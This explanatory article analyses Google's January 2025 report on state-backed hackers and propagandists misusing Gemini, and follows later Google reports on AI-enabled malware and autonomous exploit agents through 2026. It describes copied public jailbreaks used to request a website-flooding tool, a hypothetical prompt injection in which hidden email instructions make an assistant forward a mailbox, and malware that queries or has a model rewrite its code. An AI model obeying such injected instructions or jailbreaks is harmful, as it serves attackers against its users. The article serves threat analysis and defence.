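# Google's January 2025 report on attempted misuse of Gemini by state-backed hackers

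## What Google published in January 2025 and how the study was made

On 29 January 2025 Google published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a study of how government-backed hackers and online propagandists had used Gemini, its AI chatbot. Google's analysts concluded that Gemini helped these people do familiar work faster and in greater volume, but that none of them had yet used it to develop "novel capabilities". In November of the same year Google (2025) reported that attackers were now deploying new kinds of AI-enabled malware (malicious software), so the January conclusion is best read as applying only to the period it covered.

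The analysts work for Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers and propaganda operations to protect Google, its users and its customers. GTIG combines two older teams, Google's own Threat Analysis Group and Mandiant Intelligence, which came with Google's purchase of the security firm Mandiant. Google Cloud, the company's cloud-computing business, described its intelligence staff as spread across 22 countries. Each team had its own system for tracking and naming hackers, and both sets of names stayed in use after the merger. GTIG began to replace them only in July 2026, under Google's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026). The Iranian group that the January 2025 report calls APT42 is now CALANQUE ION, and the Chinese group APT41 is now SPIRE CASTLE.

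GTIG said it did the study because most discussion of attackers and AI rested on theoretical research, which can show what someone could get a model to do but not what attackers actually do with one. Google had records of attackers' actual use because it runs a popular chatbot. The analysts asked how government-backed groups were using AI in their operations, and whether any of that use amounted to "novel or unique AI-enabled attack or abuse techniques". Usage records are fairly direct evidence on the first question, but answering the second also requires a standard for what counts as novel, which Google did not supply.

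### The terms

The report covers two kinds of activity. Google uses "advanced persistent threat" (APT) to mean government-backed hacking, including espionage and destructive attacks on computer networks. APT42, an APT group, or team that does such hacking, used Gemini to look up defence experts and draft material for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. An information operation (IO) is a deceptive, coordinated attempt to influence online audiences. One example is DRAGONBRIDGE, a pro-China operation that was putting AI-generated news presenters into YouTube videos as early as 2022.

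The attack lifecycle is the sequence of stages in an intrusion. Google used a version with seven stages, which SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* describes in plainer words: researching the victim, preparing a malicious tool, delivering it, exploiting a weakness, installing malware, communicating with the compromised machine, and achieving the attacker's goal, such as stealing data or disrupting a system. Looking up a defence ministry's staff belongs to the first stage, and copying their email out of the network belongs to the last. GTIG sorted the hackers' requests by stage, which roughly shows where in an operation they wanted help.

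A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. One APT group pasted in a publicly circulating jailbreak and added a request for a tool that knocks websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Gemini replied that it could not help, and the group abandoned the session. Such a refusal is one kind of safety response, and an answer in safe, general terms is another. When APT41 asked Gemini for details of Gemini's internal systems, the answer contained only widely known facts and a remark that the rest is secret. Google used several phrases for such replies ("safety fallback", "safety filtered") without explaining whether they refer to different mechanisms.

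### Using a model and attacking through one

GTIG distinguished two ways an attacker can use a large language model, the kind of system behind Gemini. The first is to speed up a campaign by asking the model for code or the text of a phishing email, then using the result. The second is to instruct a model, or an AI agent (a model connected to software through which it can act), to carry out the harmful action itself. Google's example of the second is finding sensitive user data and sending it out.

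In an ordinary campaign, an attacker who wants a defence analyst's correspondence has a chatbot polish an email that lures the analyst to a fake login page. The model only produces text, and the harm happens elsewhere. If the analyst has an AI assistant that reads incoming mail, the attacker might instead hide instructions in a message so that the assistant forwards the mailbox. This attack depends on subverting the assistant, so a chatbot's refusal to write phishing emails would not prevent it.

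For the second kind of danger, GTIG pointed to Google's Secure AI Framework, a guide to protecting AI systems. The risks it lists include theft of the model, tampering with its training data, malicious instructions in prompts, and leaks of sensitive training data. GTIG saw no original or persistent attempts at attacks of this kind. The "overwhelming majority" of what it observed was attackers speeding up their own campaigns.

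Jailbreaks don't fit neatly into this scheme. Google discussed them under AI-focused threats and classed them as a form of prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into a model's input. But the group that wanted a website-flooding tool was seeking code for its own operations, which is campaign support. It makes more sense to treat a jailbreak as a method that can serve either purpose. The handful of attempts GTIG recorded is therefore weak evidence of how interested attackers were in turning AI systems against their owners.

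Some of the imbalance is probably also because GTIG studied a chat application, where a person mostly types a request and reads a reply. This gives the model much less room to take harmful actions than an agent with access to mailboxes and servers would have. GTIG's analysts noted that new models and agentic systems were appearing daily, and they expected attackers to change their methods as they adopted the new technology.

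### How GTIG found and read the prompts

GTIG began with government-backed hacking groups it already knew. Its analysts track these groups and their infrastructure, roughly the machines and accounts they work from, using what Google calls a wide variety of technical signals. They matched those signals against activity on Google's own platforms to connect use of Gemini with particular groups. They then examined the prompts, both by reading them and with the help of a language model. Google did not describe the signals, name the model, or explain how the analysts divided the work with it and checked its output.

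The order matters because many of the prompts look innocent by themselves, and a filter that checked only the text would probably have let them through. Google compared the Chinese groups' requests to those of an IT administrator trying to troubleshoot or automate routine tasks. One group wanted help with Impacket, a programming toolkit for network protocols that has many legitimate uses, and GTIG classed the request as malicious because of who was asking. North Korean users drafted cover letters and asked about average salaries. Job seekers do the same, but GTIG linked these requests to North Korea's known practice of placing IT workers in Western companies under false identities.

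In at least one case, the analysts had stronger evidence than a group's reputation. A North Korean group asked Gemini about organisations it had previously targeted with phishing and malware, in campaigns that Google had detected and disrupted, so two sets of records collected for different purposes agreed. The analysts also judged most of the limited Russian APT use to be benign, which shows that they did not treat everything a known group typed as part of an attack.

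The method is good for interpreting the behaviour of groups GTIG had identified, but much less useful for studying others, which limits how far the conclusion applies.

The analysis covers the Gemini web application, the chatbot that anyone can open in a browser. Google referred to a "period of analysis" without giving dates, but a spokesperson told TechTarget that the research ran over the course of 2024 (*Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*). Google also did not specify which versions of the Gemini model answered the prompts, and it reported usage mostly as shares and numbers of groups, without totals for prompts or accounts.

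A few passages add context from GTIG's wider tracking rather than from the Gemini prompts. One describes North Korean hackers and IT workers using other companies' AI tools, including image generators and writing assistants. Another covers criminals out for money, who are otherwise outside the study. In 2023 and 2024, GTIG saw sellers on underground forums advertise chatbots such as FraudGPT and WormGPT as free of safety restrictions. These advertisements are evidence of what the sellers promised, but weaker evidence of what their products could do.

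### The week of publication

Google released the study as part of *AI and security* (2025), a collection of five articles from the same day that also included recommendations for policymakers, initiatives for protecting users and an essay by Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs. In the essay, *AI and the future of national security*, Walker used the study's main finding to argue that defenders were still ahead of attackers. He also asked the US government for trade and export policies that would help American firms outcompete Chinese ones in AI infrastructure, faster government purchasing of AI and cloud services, and closer cooperation with industry on cyber defence.

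Competition with China was in the news that week. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) had released R1, a model it described as performing on a par with OpenAI's o1, under a licence that let anyone download, adapt and sell it. A week later the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% in a day, a loss of roughly $600 billion in market value according to Fortune's *DeepSeek* (2025). Walker did not name DeepSeek, but wrote of "powerful new models" that a wide variety of actors could use. Lazzaro (2025), in *Google’s Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn’t unlocked new attacks*, explicitly connected the findings to the geopolitical worries that R1 had raised.

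GTIG could examine these prompts because they passed through Google's servers. A group that downloads a capable model such as R1 and runs it on its own machines leaves no such record with Google or any other provider.

Google had a political use for the finding on the day it came out. That doesn't suggest that the analysts misread the prompts, but it is a reason to separate their observations from the arguments the company based on them. Google's account of the study also changed a little after publication. The company presented the study at the Munich Security Conference in February, and in a *Cloud CISO Perspectives* newsletter about the event, Venables and Kiel (2025) credited Gemini's built-in safeguards with preventing more disruptive uses. GTIG had reported that the safeguards restricted harmful content, but it had also judged that current language models on their own were unlikely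 to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. If that judgement was right, the safeguards had less to prevent than Venables and Kiel imply.

### The reports of February 2024

Google said its findings were consistent with those of "industry peers" but did not name any. SC Media linked the remark to two reports that Microsoft and OpenAI had published on 14 February 2024 about a joint investigation.

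Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) profiled five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's models. Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft ties to Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar. Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, looked for experts on the country and drafted text probably meant for phishing them. The Iranian group Crimson Sandstorm wanted phishing emails and help with programming and avoiding detection. Two Chinese groups were still trying the technology out. Charcoal Typhoon used it mainly for scripts and translation, and Salmon Typhoon used it much like a search engine. Microsoft concluded that attackers were treating AI as "another productivity tool" and said it had not yet seen particularly novel or unique AI-enabled techniques. GTIG repeated that last phrase almost word for word in its research question a year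 later.

OpenAI closed the five groups' accounts and concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking tasks. It based this conclusion on the groups' behaviour and on earlier tests of GPT-4, then its leading model. OpenAI had run those tests with outside security experts and compared the model with what attackers could already do using public tools without AI. Google reported no comparable test in January 2025, so its conclusion about capabilities depends on what it saw attackers attempt and what Gemini gave them.

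The closest precedent for information operations is OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024). OpenAI had closed accounts linked to several such operations and found that its services had not significantly increased their audiences. GTIG similarly observed that DRAGONBRIDGE's AI-generated videos had not drawn significantly more engagement from real viewers.

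The two studies agree, but they are hard to compare. Google's was much broader, covering APT groups from more than 20 countries against Microsoft's five examples. But those five were a sample from the more than 300 hacking groups and other threat actors that Microsoft tracked, so the difference doesn't show how far the practice had spread in a year. Matching the groups is also difficult. Microsoft's Forest Blizzard overlaps with the group others call APT28, which Google has since renamed LAKE RELIC, and GTIG warns that direct comparisons are rarely possible because no two organisations see the same activity.

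The larger difficulty is that Microsoft's analysts, like Google's, began with the infrastructure of known groups. Microsoft passed its findings to OpenAI, which looked for matching use of its models. The studies' agreement is therefore fairly good evidence that known state-backed groups were using more than one company's chatbot for routine work, but much weaker evidence about groups that none of these companies had recognised.

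## What the groups asked Gemini for and what it refused

Government-backed groups mostly asked Gemini for ordinary help with explanations, translations, code, and facts about organisations they might target. APT groups from more than 20 countries used the chatbot, but Google described the activity of only four of those countries. Iran and China accounted for the most use.

| Country | APT groups | IO groups |
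|---|---|---|
| Iran | over 10 | 8 |
| China | over 20 | 3 |
| North Korea | 9 | none reported |
| Russia | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum total | 42 | 15 |

Google did not add these numbers up. Counting "over 10" as 10 and "over 20" as 20 gives 42 APT groups and 15 IO groups. The total of 57 is evidently the source of the "over 57 distinct threat actors" in The Hacker News' *AI for Cyber Operations* (2025). SC Media counted only the hackers and arrived at "more than 40". A second SC Media item, *Generative AI exploited by dozens of state-backed hackers*, took the 57 from The Hacker News and called them all APT groups, although 15 were IO groups. The statement is probably true anyway, because at least 17 countries that Google did not describe had one or more APT groups using Gemini, which brings the minimum number of APT groups to 59.

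Iranian APT groups were the heaviest users of Gemini, although Google counted about twice as many Chinese groups. Google published no totals for prompts. The closest figure comes from *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), which drew on over 12,000 instances of AI use in cyberattacks from GTIG's records, though these seem to extend beyond Gemini.

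### The hacking groups

Google saw Iranian hackers use Gemini to research defence organisations, dissidents, drones, Israel's missile defences and publicly known software flaws, and to debug scripts. APT42 accounted for over 30% of Iranian APT use. It used Gemini to research its targets and to write phishing material on cybersecurity themes, some of it tailored to a US defence organisation. It also asked for translations into fluent English. The group usually impersonates people, so it needs emails that read naturally. According to The Hacker News, Mandiant had revealed in May 2024 that APT42 was posing as journalists and event organisers to reach activists, academics and media organisations.

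Google was not quite consistent about what APT42 mainly did. It put phishing first in its summary, but later wrote that the group mostly researched publicly known vulnerabilities, including by asking for a list of critical ones from 2023. Perhaps phishing was the group's purpose, but more of its prompts were about vulnerabilities. APT42 also wanted help preparing training material on how red teams, which attack an organisation to test its defences, can use AI. Google took this as a sign that the group was working out how to use AI in its own attacks.

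Google compared the Chinese groups to an IT administrator. One group, for example, asked Gemini how to install an Outlook add-in on every computer in a network without the users noticing, how to read Windows event logs remotely, and how to find the addresses of the administrators' machines. Google judged that many of the Chinese groups' coding requests were meant to deepen their access to networks they had already entered.

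Chinese groups also used Gemini to choose and study targets. They looked up the US military, American IT companies, the address ranges of US government networks and public information about US intelligence staff. They also asked for the domain names of targets in eight countries, mostly government agencies. One group tried and failed to get help reverse-engineering Carbon Black, a security product that watches computers for signs of intrusion. The same group pasted in compiled Python code and asked Gemini to turn it back into readable form. Google said it did not know why the group wanted this.

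The most distinctive North Korean use of Gemini was for seeking jobs. The group that drafted cover letters also wrote work proposals and asked about jobs on LinkedIn. Google says the scheme behind such requests has affected hundreds of American companies and involves thousands of North Koreans who work under false identities and send their wages home to the regime. Other North Korean requests were closer to conventional espionage. The groups researched companies in 11 sectors and 13 countries, and asked about the locations and security of South Korean nuclear power plants. Gemini answered the questions about the plants with facts that were also available through an online search.

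Russian hackers made few requests, and most were benign. One group, however, asked Gemini for help rewriting publicly available malware in another programming language, adding encryption to code, and understanding some malicious code. Computer Weekly's *How government hackers are trying to exploit Google Gemini AI* described the interest in encryption as possible evidence of ties between the Russian state and ransomware gangs, who lock victims' files and demand payment. The request is weak evidence of such ties, because malware authors also use encryption to hide their programs, and ordinary programmers use it all the time.

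Google offered three possible reasons for the low Russian use and did not choose between them:

- The groups may have avoided Western platforms for fear of monitoring.
- They may have used Russian AI tools, or run models on their own machines.
- They may simply have preferred another Western company's model.

The last explanation has some support from Microsoft's 2024 report, which described the Russian group Forest Blizzard using OpenAI's models. Under all three explanations, Russian groups could still be using AI heavily elsewhere, so the Gemini figures don't show that they lack interest in it.

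### The propaganda operations

Iran's lead was much clearer among information operations, where its eight groups sent three quarters of all the prompts. CPO Magazine's *Google’s Gemini AI Abused by Multiple State-Sponsored Hackers for Cyber Attacks* wrongly reported this as Iran's share of all use by government-linked actors. Google published no equivalent percentage for Iranian hackers.

The Iranian operators mostly used Gemini to work on text. They translated news-like articles, asked Gemini to explain phrases in them, and had it rewrite passages, including some on immigration and crime, in a chosen style or tone. They wanted native-sounding English and headlines that would do well in search engines. One request was for a report critical of Bahrain. Google connected these requests to the Iranian groups' established habit of mixing borrowed and original content, for which a translation and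 paraphrasing tool is well suited.

DRAGONBRIDGE, the operation with the AI-generated news presenters, accounted for about three quarters of the Chinese use. It mainly used Gemini for reference, asking about the features of social media platforms, politics in the US and Taiwan, and other subjects of interest to the Chinese government. It asked for articles or other content in only a handful of cases. Iran accounted for at least three quarters of all IO prompts, so DRAGONBRIDGE can have sent no more than about a fifth of the total. Yet Google called DRAGONBRIDGE the most prolific IO actor it tracks, so how much an operation used Gemini is evidently a poor guide to how much propaganda it puts out.

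Half of the Russian IO use came from a group Google calls KRYMSKYBRIDGE, which has ties to a consulting firm that works with the Russian government. About 40% came from people associated with organisations that the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin once controlled. The Russian operators mostly did general research on the war in Ukraine and on online services, but they also asked about tools for building chatbots and working with language models. Google thought they might want to run AI systems on their own infrastructure. That would fit the suggestion that Russian hackers were running models locally, though the hackers and the propagandists are different groups.

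Google could document that these operations used Gemini to help produce propaganda, but it did not report how many people saw the text or whether it persuaded anyone. Its only evidence on audiences concerned AI-generated images and videos that DRAGONBRIDGE made with other tools.

### The passage on criminals

Google's passage on criminals draws on underground forums, GTIG's wider tracking and media reports, not on Gemini records. Besides the advertisements for unrestricted chatbots, Google mentioned business email compromise, in which a fraudster impersonates a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. GTIG had seen evidence of criminals using manipulated voice and video in these scams. Google relied on press coverage for the claim that criminals had used WormGPT to write more persuasive messages.

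A later study gives some reason to doubt that the advertised chatbots mattered much. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. It found that criminals had mostly adopted mainstream AI products, and that commentators had overstated the role of jailbroken models in teaching people to hack. Beginners got little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts already in circulation, while people who could already program used chatbots to check errors and look things up. That is close to what GTIG saw state-backed groups do with Gemini, but the study deliberately excluded state hackers, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

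### Whether the safeguards held

The people who tried to get around Gemini's safeguards made little effort. The few jailbreaks Google recorded were all copied from public sources, and other users reworded a request or sent it again. Google reported that none of these attempts worked.

One of the failed attempts got a partial answer. The group that wanted a website-flooding tool also used a jailbreak to ask for help encoding text from a file and writing it into a program. Gemini supplied Python code for a simple conversion between data formats, then refused to provide the same code in another scripting language. The conversion is harmless by itself, so Google could reasonably count the attempt as a failure. But Google did not explain why one version was acceptable and the other wasn't, and the reason is hard to see.

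The jailbreak attempts were few and crude, so they were an easy test. Their failure shows that Gemini could resist well-known jailbreaks from people who soon gave up, but it tells us little about how the safeguards would have held up against a determined group.

Google wrote that Gemini had produced no malware or other "content that could plausibly be used in a successful malicious campaign". If this covers everything Gemini wrote for the groups in the study, it is very hard to reconcile with the rest of Google's report. APT42 used Gemini to craft phishing material, and a successful phishing campaign needs well-written emails. Gemini also gave a North Korean group several versions of code for recording from a webcam. It gave another North Korean group short pieces of code that check whether a program is running inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that security analysts often use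 to study malware safely. Google listed this request as help with evading such analysis.

None of this proves that the material was used in a successful attack. Google did not say whether APT42 sent the emails, and GTIG took the repeated requests for webcam code as a sign that the group making them was frustrated with the answers. But "could plausibly be used" is a low standard, and fluent text aimed at a defence organisation meets it. Google also concluded that the groups were gaining productivity from Gemini, which would be unlikely if nothing it gave them was useful in their campaigns.

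In context, the sentence seems to mean only that Gemini gave no usable help with attacks on Google's own products. It ends a passage about attempts to abuse those products, such as phishing Gmail users, stealing data from the Chrome browser and getting around the checks on new Google accounts. Just before it, Google wrote that "these attempts were unsuccessful", and just after it, Google turned to its own defences. This narrower reading is compatible with everything Google reported about phishing text and code for other purposes.

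Press coverage split along these lines, mostly without saying so. Computer Weekly quoted the sentence together with the lines about Google's products. TechTarget quoted it after an account of the Chinese group's failure with Carbon Black, where it seems to apply to all of Gemini's output. SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) went further, saying that the safeguards had prevented the use of Gemini for phishing or malware development, which APT42's phishing material contradicts. Lazzaro separated the two matters, reporting that Gemini had helped with malicious content and that the attempts to abuse Google's products had failed.

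The narrow reading is probably right, since it fits where the sentence appears and doesn't have Google plainly contradicting itself. Readers still have to take the claim partly on trust, because Google listed several North Korean requests aimed at its products but did not describe Gemini's reply to each. One request was to convert part of a Chrome data-stealing program into another programming language.

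Google reported that Gemini helped with common tasks, including simple coding, but gave safety responses when a task was more elaborate or openly malicious. Alex Delamotte, a threat researcher at SentinelLabs, the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne, told TechTarget that Google's findings matched what she and other researchers had seen. But she said attackers were readily using models to generate code that "is not inherently malicious". Such code can speed up an operation without breaking the model's rules. She compared it to the way red teams save development time by building on open-source projects.

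Delamotte's example was the Chinese request for code to read Windows event logs, but Google reported that the group asked for the code and did not say that Gemini provided it. The North Korean cases support her better because Google confirmed that Gemini supplied code. Sergey Shykevich of the security firm Check Point similarly told TechTarget that attackers were generating phishing emails and scripts, though he had seen no sophisticated or new malware.

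OpenAI later described the same pattern on its own service in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025). It wrote that its models had consistently refused openly malicious requests, and that the hackers it caught had mostly made "otherwise innocuous requests" and probably used the results maliciously elsewhere. It found no evidence that they had gained novel capabilities. To catch such people without obstructing other users, OpenAI looked for patterns in a user's behaviour over time and gave less weight to any single exchange.

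That approach, like GTIG's, follows fairly directly from Delamotte's point, since refusing more requests for ordinary code would mostly inconvenience ordinary programmers. Even if faster work of this kind isn't a new ability, it is still help that Gemini's refusals did not prevent. By November 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), some actors had also obtained help that Gemini at first refused, and Google had strengthened its safeguards in response.

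## Productivity gains versus novel capabilities

Google's conclusion depends on a contrast between "productivity gains" and "novel capabilities". A productivity gain means that someone does a known task faster, more often or with less skill. Google did not define "novel capability", which can mean at least three things.

### What "novel capability" could mean

A novel capability could mean an attack technique that nobody had used before. It could also mean an ability that is new to a particular group, such as writing its own malware after years of relying on other people's, or speed or scale that no human team could reach, even if every step is familiar.

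Phishing is decades old, but if hackers who write poor English began sending fluent emails to American defence analysts, they could deceive people they couldn't deceive before. A campaign in which software researched a million people individually and kept up a separate conversation with each would still be phishing, but no human team could run it.

If "novel capability" means a new technique, it differs from a productivity gain, because a group can do a known task faster without inventing anything. On the other readings, the two overlap. A group may manage a task for the first time because the task now takes less skill, and a group that keeps getting faster may eventually outpace any human team. Google could therefore be right about the productivity gains and still have overlooked novel capabilities among them.

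Google seems to have used "novel capabilities" mostly to mean new techniques. Its analysts looked for "novel or unique" ones, and GTIG told TechTarget that the hackers had researched "existing and previously published techniques" for avoiding detection, moving through networks and gaining higher privileges. The software flaws they researched were also already public. This is reasonable evidence that the groups were not inventing techniques in their conversations with Gemini, though they could have done so elsewhere.

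The evidence on new abilities is thinner, and some of it points the other way. Showing that a group had gained none would require comparing what it could do before and after it started using Gemini, and Google published no such comparison. Its statement that it had not seen attackers "expand their capabilities" appears in the passage about abuse of Google's own products. Elsewhere it described generative AI as a learning tool that helps less skilled attackers build tools more quickly and "incorporate existing techniques". Google counted this as productivity, but a technique that a group had not used before is a new ability for that group, however old the technique is.

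Google compared skilled attackers' use of generative AI to their use of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two tools that mostly package what experts already knew how to do. Metasploit is a framework that collects ready-made attacks on known flaws, so that security testers don't have to write their own. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that testers use to imitate an intruder inside a network. Criminals and spies have long used pirated copies of it.

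Google compared generative AI to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, which made competent intrusions easier and gave people abilities they would have struggled to build themselves. The comparison sounds reassuring because the security industry has dealt with these tools for years, but a similar effect from generative AI would matter a lot to defenders whether or not anyone calls it novel. Google applied the comparison only to skilled attackers, who mainly save time, though it arguably fits less skilled ones better.

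Rodriguez and colleagues avoided the question of novelty by using Mandiant's detailed records of real attacks to look for bottlenecks, the steps that take attackers the most time, effort or skill. For phishing, their initial list had three: gathering information about the target, creating the malicious file or link, and getting it to the target. They expected AI to help by sifting public information about possible victims and by writing convincing emails and websites. APT42's use of Gemini to research targets and write phishing text closely matches this description. Such help doesn't require a new technique, but it can determine whether a group attempts an attack.

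*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates scale from ability. Its measure of scale, "volume uplift", is the number of attempts per attacker multiplied by the number of attackers when AI is available, divided by the same product without AI. If AI doubled the number of attackers and tripled the attempts each one made, the volume uplift would be six. "Target uplift" is the extent to which someone who used to attack small victims can take on larger and perhaps better-defended ones. It has no simple formula.

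In the paper's models, attack volume rose most in scenarios of phishing and data breaches by relatively unskilled attackers, and fell in the scenario of espionage by the most capable attackers using current AI. These modelled estimates can't show what happened on Gemini, but they suggest that a study of government-backed groups could miss much of the growth in attacks.

### The argument that defenders were ahead

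In his essay for Google, Kent Walker restated the finding and continued: "In other words, the defenders are still ahead — for now." The phrase "in other words" makes this sound like a restatement, but it is an inference with an unstated step. Spelled out, the argument is roughly:

1. Attackers use AI only for known techniques.
2. Defenders can protect themselves against known techniques.
3. So defenders are still ahead.

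The first claim had some independent support. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point, which does its own research, told TechTarget that the company's findings aligned closely with Google's, and that attackers were mainly using AI "to streamline their daily activities". Still, the word "only" goes beyond what either company could know, since each was describing the attackers it could see.

The second claim is true in principle. A known flaw usually has an update that fixes it, security software can recognise known malware, and staff can learn to distrust unexpected login pages. In practice, organisations leave updates uninstalled and people click on links. Walker's essay begins with attackers infiltrating American telecommunications networks, energy grids and water plants, and later cites Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, two hacking campaigns that the US government attributes to China. The defenders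 of those networks were not ahead in any ordinary sense. Walker probably meant only that AI had not yet tipped the balance further towards attackers.

Even that weaker claim depends on how much faster and more numerous the attacks become. A filter that stops 99.9% of phishing emails lets through about one in 1,000. If AI lets attackers send 100,000 emails of the same quality instead of 1,000, about 100 get through instead of one, even though the filter works as well as before. This assumes that each email has an independent chance of success. If the filter catches all of them for the same reason, sending more won't help. The effect also depends on whether the defense is automated. Software can check 100 times as many emails at little extra cost, but an analyst who investigates each alert by hand cannot keep up.

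Speed also matters because publishing a patch shows attackers roughly where the flaw was, and they can then target anyone who hasn't installed it. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reported that in late August 2026 attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers as zero-days, meaning before the vendor knew of the flaws or had fixed them. Within a day of the flaws' disclosure, security researchers and the firm Huntress Labs had used language models to produce working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also relied on language models hit hundreds of organisations. A company that installs patches once a month would have installed the fix too late.

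Defenders can patch faster, but doing so may cause outages. Gil (2026), in *AI May Be Breaking Everything*, relayed a Washington Sun report that the US National Security Agency and Wall Street executives had blamed recent outages on the rush to fix flaws found by AI. A congressional official said they were trying to install more patches at once "than the system was designed for". The Sun's report relies on unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence about any particular outage, but it does make it less plausible that defenders can always answer faster attacks with faster patching.

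Attackers who use only known techniques can still get past defences, because a defence that works against attacks at one speed and volume can fail at another. Google reported that AI was increasing both but did not measure by how much, so its report can't show whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

Walker's three policy requests, on AI infrastructure, government purchasing and cyber defence, depend on the finding to different degrees. The request for closer cooperation on cyber defence follows from it most naturally. Walker wanted companies and government to share good practice through groups such as the Coalition for Secure AI, and to use AI to test defences and find flaws in widely used software. These measures make sense whether defenders are ahead of attackers or behind them. The study gives less support to his case for American leadership in chips and data centres, because the hackers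 were using an American company's chatbot, and a bigger lead over China would not by itself have stopped them from using Gemini.

Writing in Fortune the day after publication, Lazzaro accepted Google's finding but thought there was a high risk that hackers would find new uses for AI, and warned that "we shouldn't get complacent". She compared AI to cloud computing, which had greatly expanded what attackers could exploit, and expected AI to be even more transformative. This analogy is not strong evidence, but GTIG's later reports mostly support her caution.

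### From new malware to autonomous attacks

Since November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) has updated the January 2025 study in a series of reports called the AI Threat Tracker. In the first, GTIG said that attackers were "no longer" using AI just for productivity gains. It listed five malware families with "novel AI capabilities", three of which it had observed in operations and two of which it considered experimental.

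PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian group APT28 used against Ukraine, was one of the three. Malware normally carries its commands with it, but PROMPTSTEAL queried a language model for commands while running, then used them to gather documents and information about the infected computer. GTIG had not previously seen malware query a model in a live operation. PROMPTFLUX, one of the two experimental families, was meant to have Gemini rewrite its code to avoid recognition by antivirus software. Its author had left the self-rewriting function switched off, and GTIG judged that the program could not yet compromise a device or network.

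Having malware query a model during an attack was a new technique. But PROMPTSTEAL used it to collect files, which malware has done for decades, and GTIG did not report that APT28 stole anything it couldn't have stolen otherwise. Whether this counts as a novel capability depends on whether one judges the program by how it works or by what it achieves.

GTIG's labels for individual groups were also inconsistent. A suspected Chinese group used Gemini for help with kinds of systems it did not know well, including cloud infrastructure, and GTIG filed this under "productivity vs. novel capabilities". The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros used Gemini for research while it moved from public hacking tools to custom malware, and GTIG called that change "an evolution in the group's capability". Both groups appear to have gained new abilities, although GTIG did not establish that either needed Gemini to do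 so. TEMP.Zagros also gave Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt its campaign.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) wrote that it had not yet seen APT or IO actors achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". This is a much higher bar than the one in the January 2025 conclusion, though the two sound similar. The same 2026 report described attackers experimenting with "novel capabilities" in malware, mostly as proofs of concept. By then GTIG was evidently willing to call a capability novel without thinking it changed much.

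Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported more serious cases in May 2026. It had found criminals preparing to attack many victims with a zero-day exploit, and had high confidence that an AI model had helped them find the flaw and write the exploit. The code was unusually tidy, full of explanatory notes, and included an invented severity score. GTIG did not believe the model was Gemini. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, but attackers still needed a valid username and password. Google worked with the vendor and may have stopped the campaign before it began.

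Lazzaro had noted in January 2025 that the hackers were not using AI to discover new flaws, so this was a substantial change. Still, it was a new flaw used in a familiar kind of attack, since people have bypassed login checks for as long as login checks have existed. It may also have been a new ability for these criminals, but that depends on whether they could have found the flaw unaided.

The same report described APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. GTIG judged that the resulting arsenal would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance". This is close to saying that the work was beyond the scale of a human team, but "impractical" is weaker than "impossible", and a large enough staff could presumably have done it. The flaws were already public, so a search for only new techniques would have missed this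 activity. Propaganda had changed less, and GTIG still saw no breakthrough capabilities for information operations.

By September the emphasis had moved to speed. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reported on a financially motivated attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems, then used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials, all in less than six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker built the system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions, and the system solved technical problems without an operator.

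ITPro noted that this speed and scale are usually associated with larger, better-funded groups. If so, human teams could already do something similar, and the main change was who could do it. This is probably a new ability for a small attacker, but Google's investigators only suspected who was responsible, so it is hard to say what that attacker could do before. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, expected criminals to favour attacks "faster than we can respond to".

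*Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, a November 2026 report by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), describes a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. Two months earlier, according to Riley, GTIG had not seen any such use. GTIG found the system, which it called exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left exposed. The system watched for security updates to popular web applications, worked out which flaw each one fixed, and wrote and launched attacks on that flaw. The server also held data stolen from victims.

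*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported that Google's analysts believed the attack was the first run from end to end by AI. The Google statement it quoted is narrower, referring to the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop". A person had still set the system up. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) pointed out that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, so its practical effect is hard to judge.

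Skilled hackers have long studied patches to learn what they fix, but now no person needs to do it. But Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quoted GTIG's view that such systems "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch. Many AI-written exploits also don't work. After two flaws in the programming language PHP were patched on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto reported that most failed.

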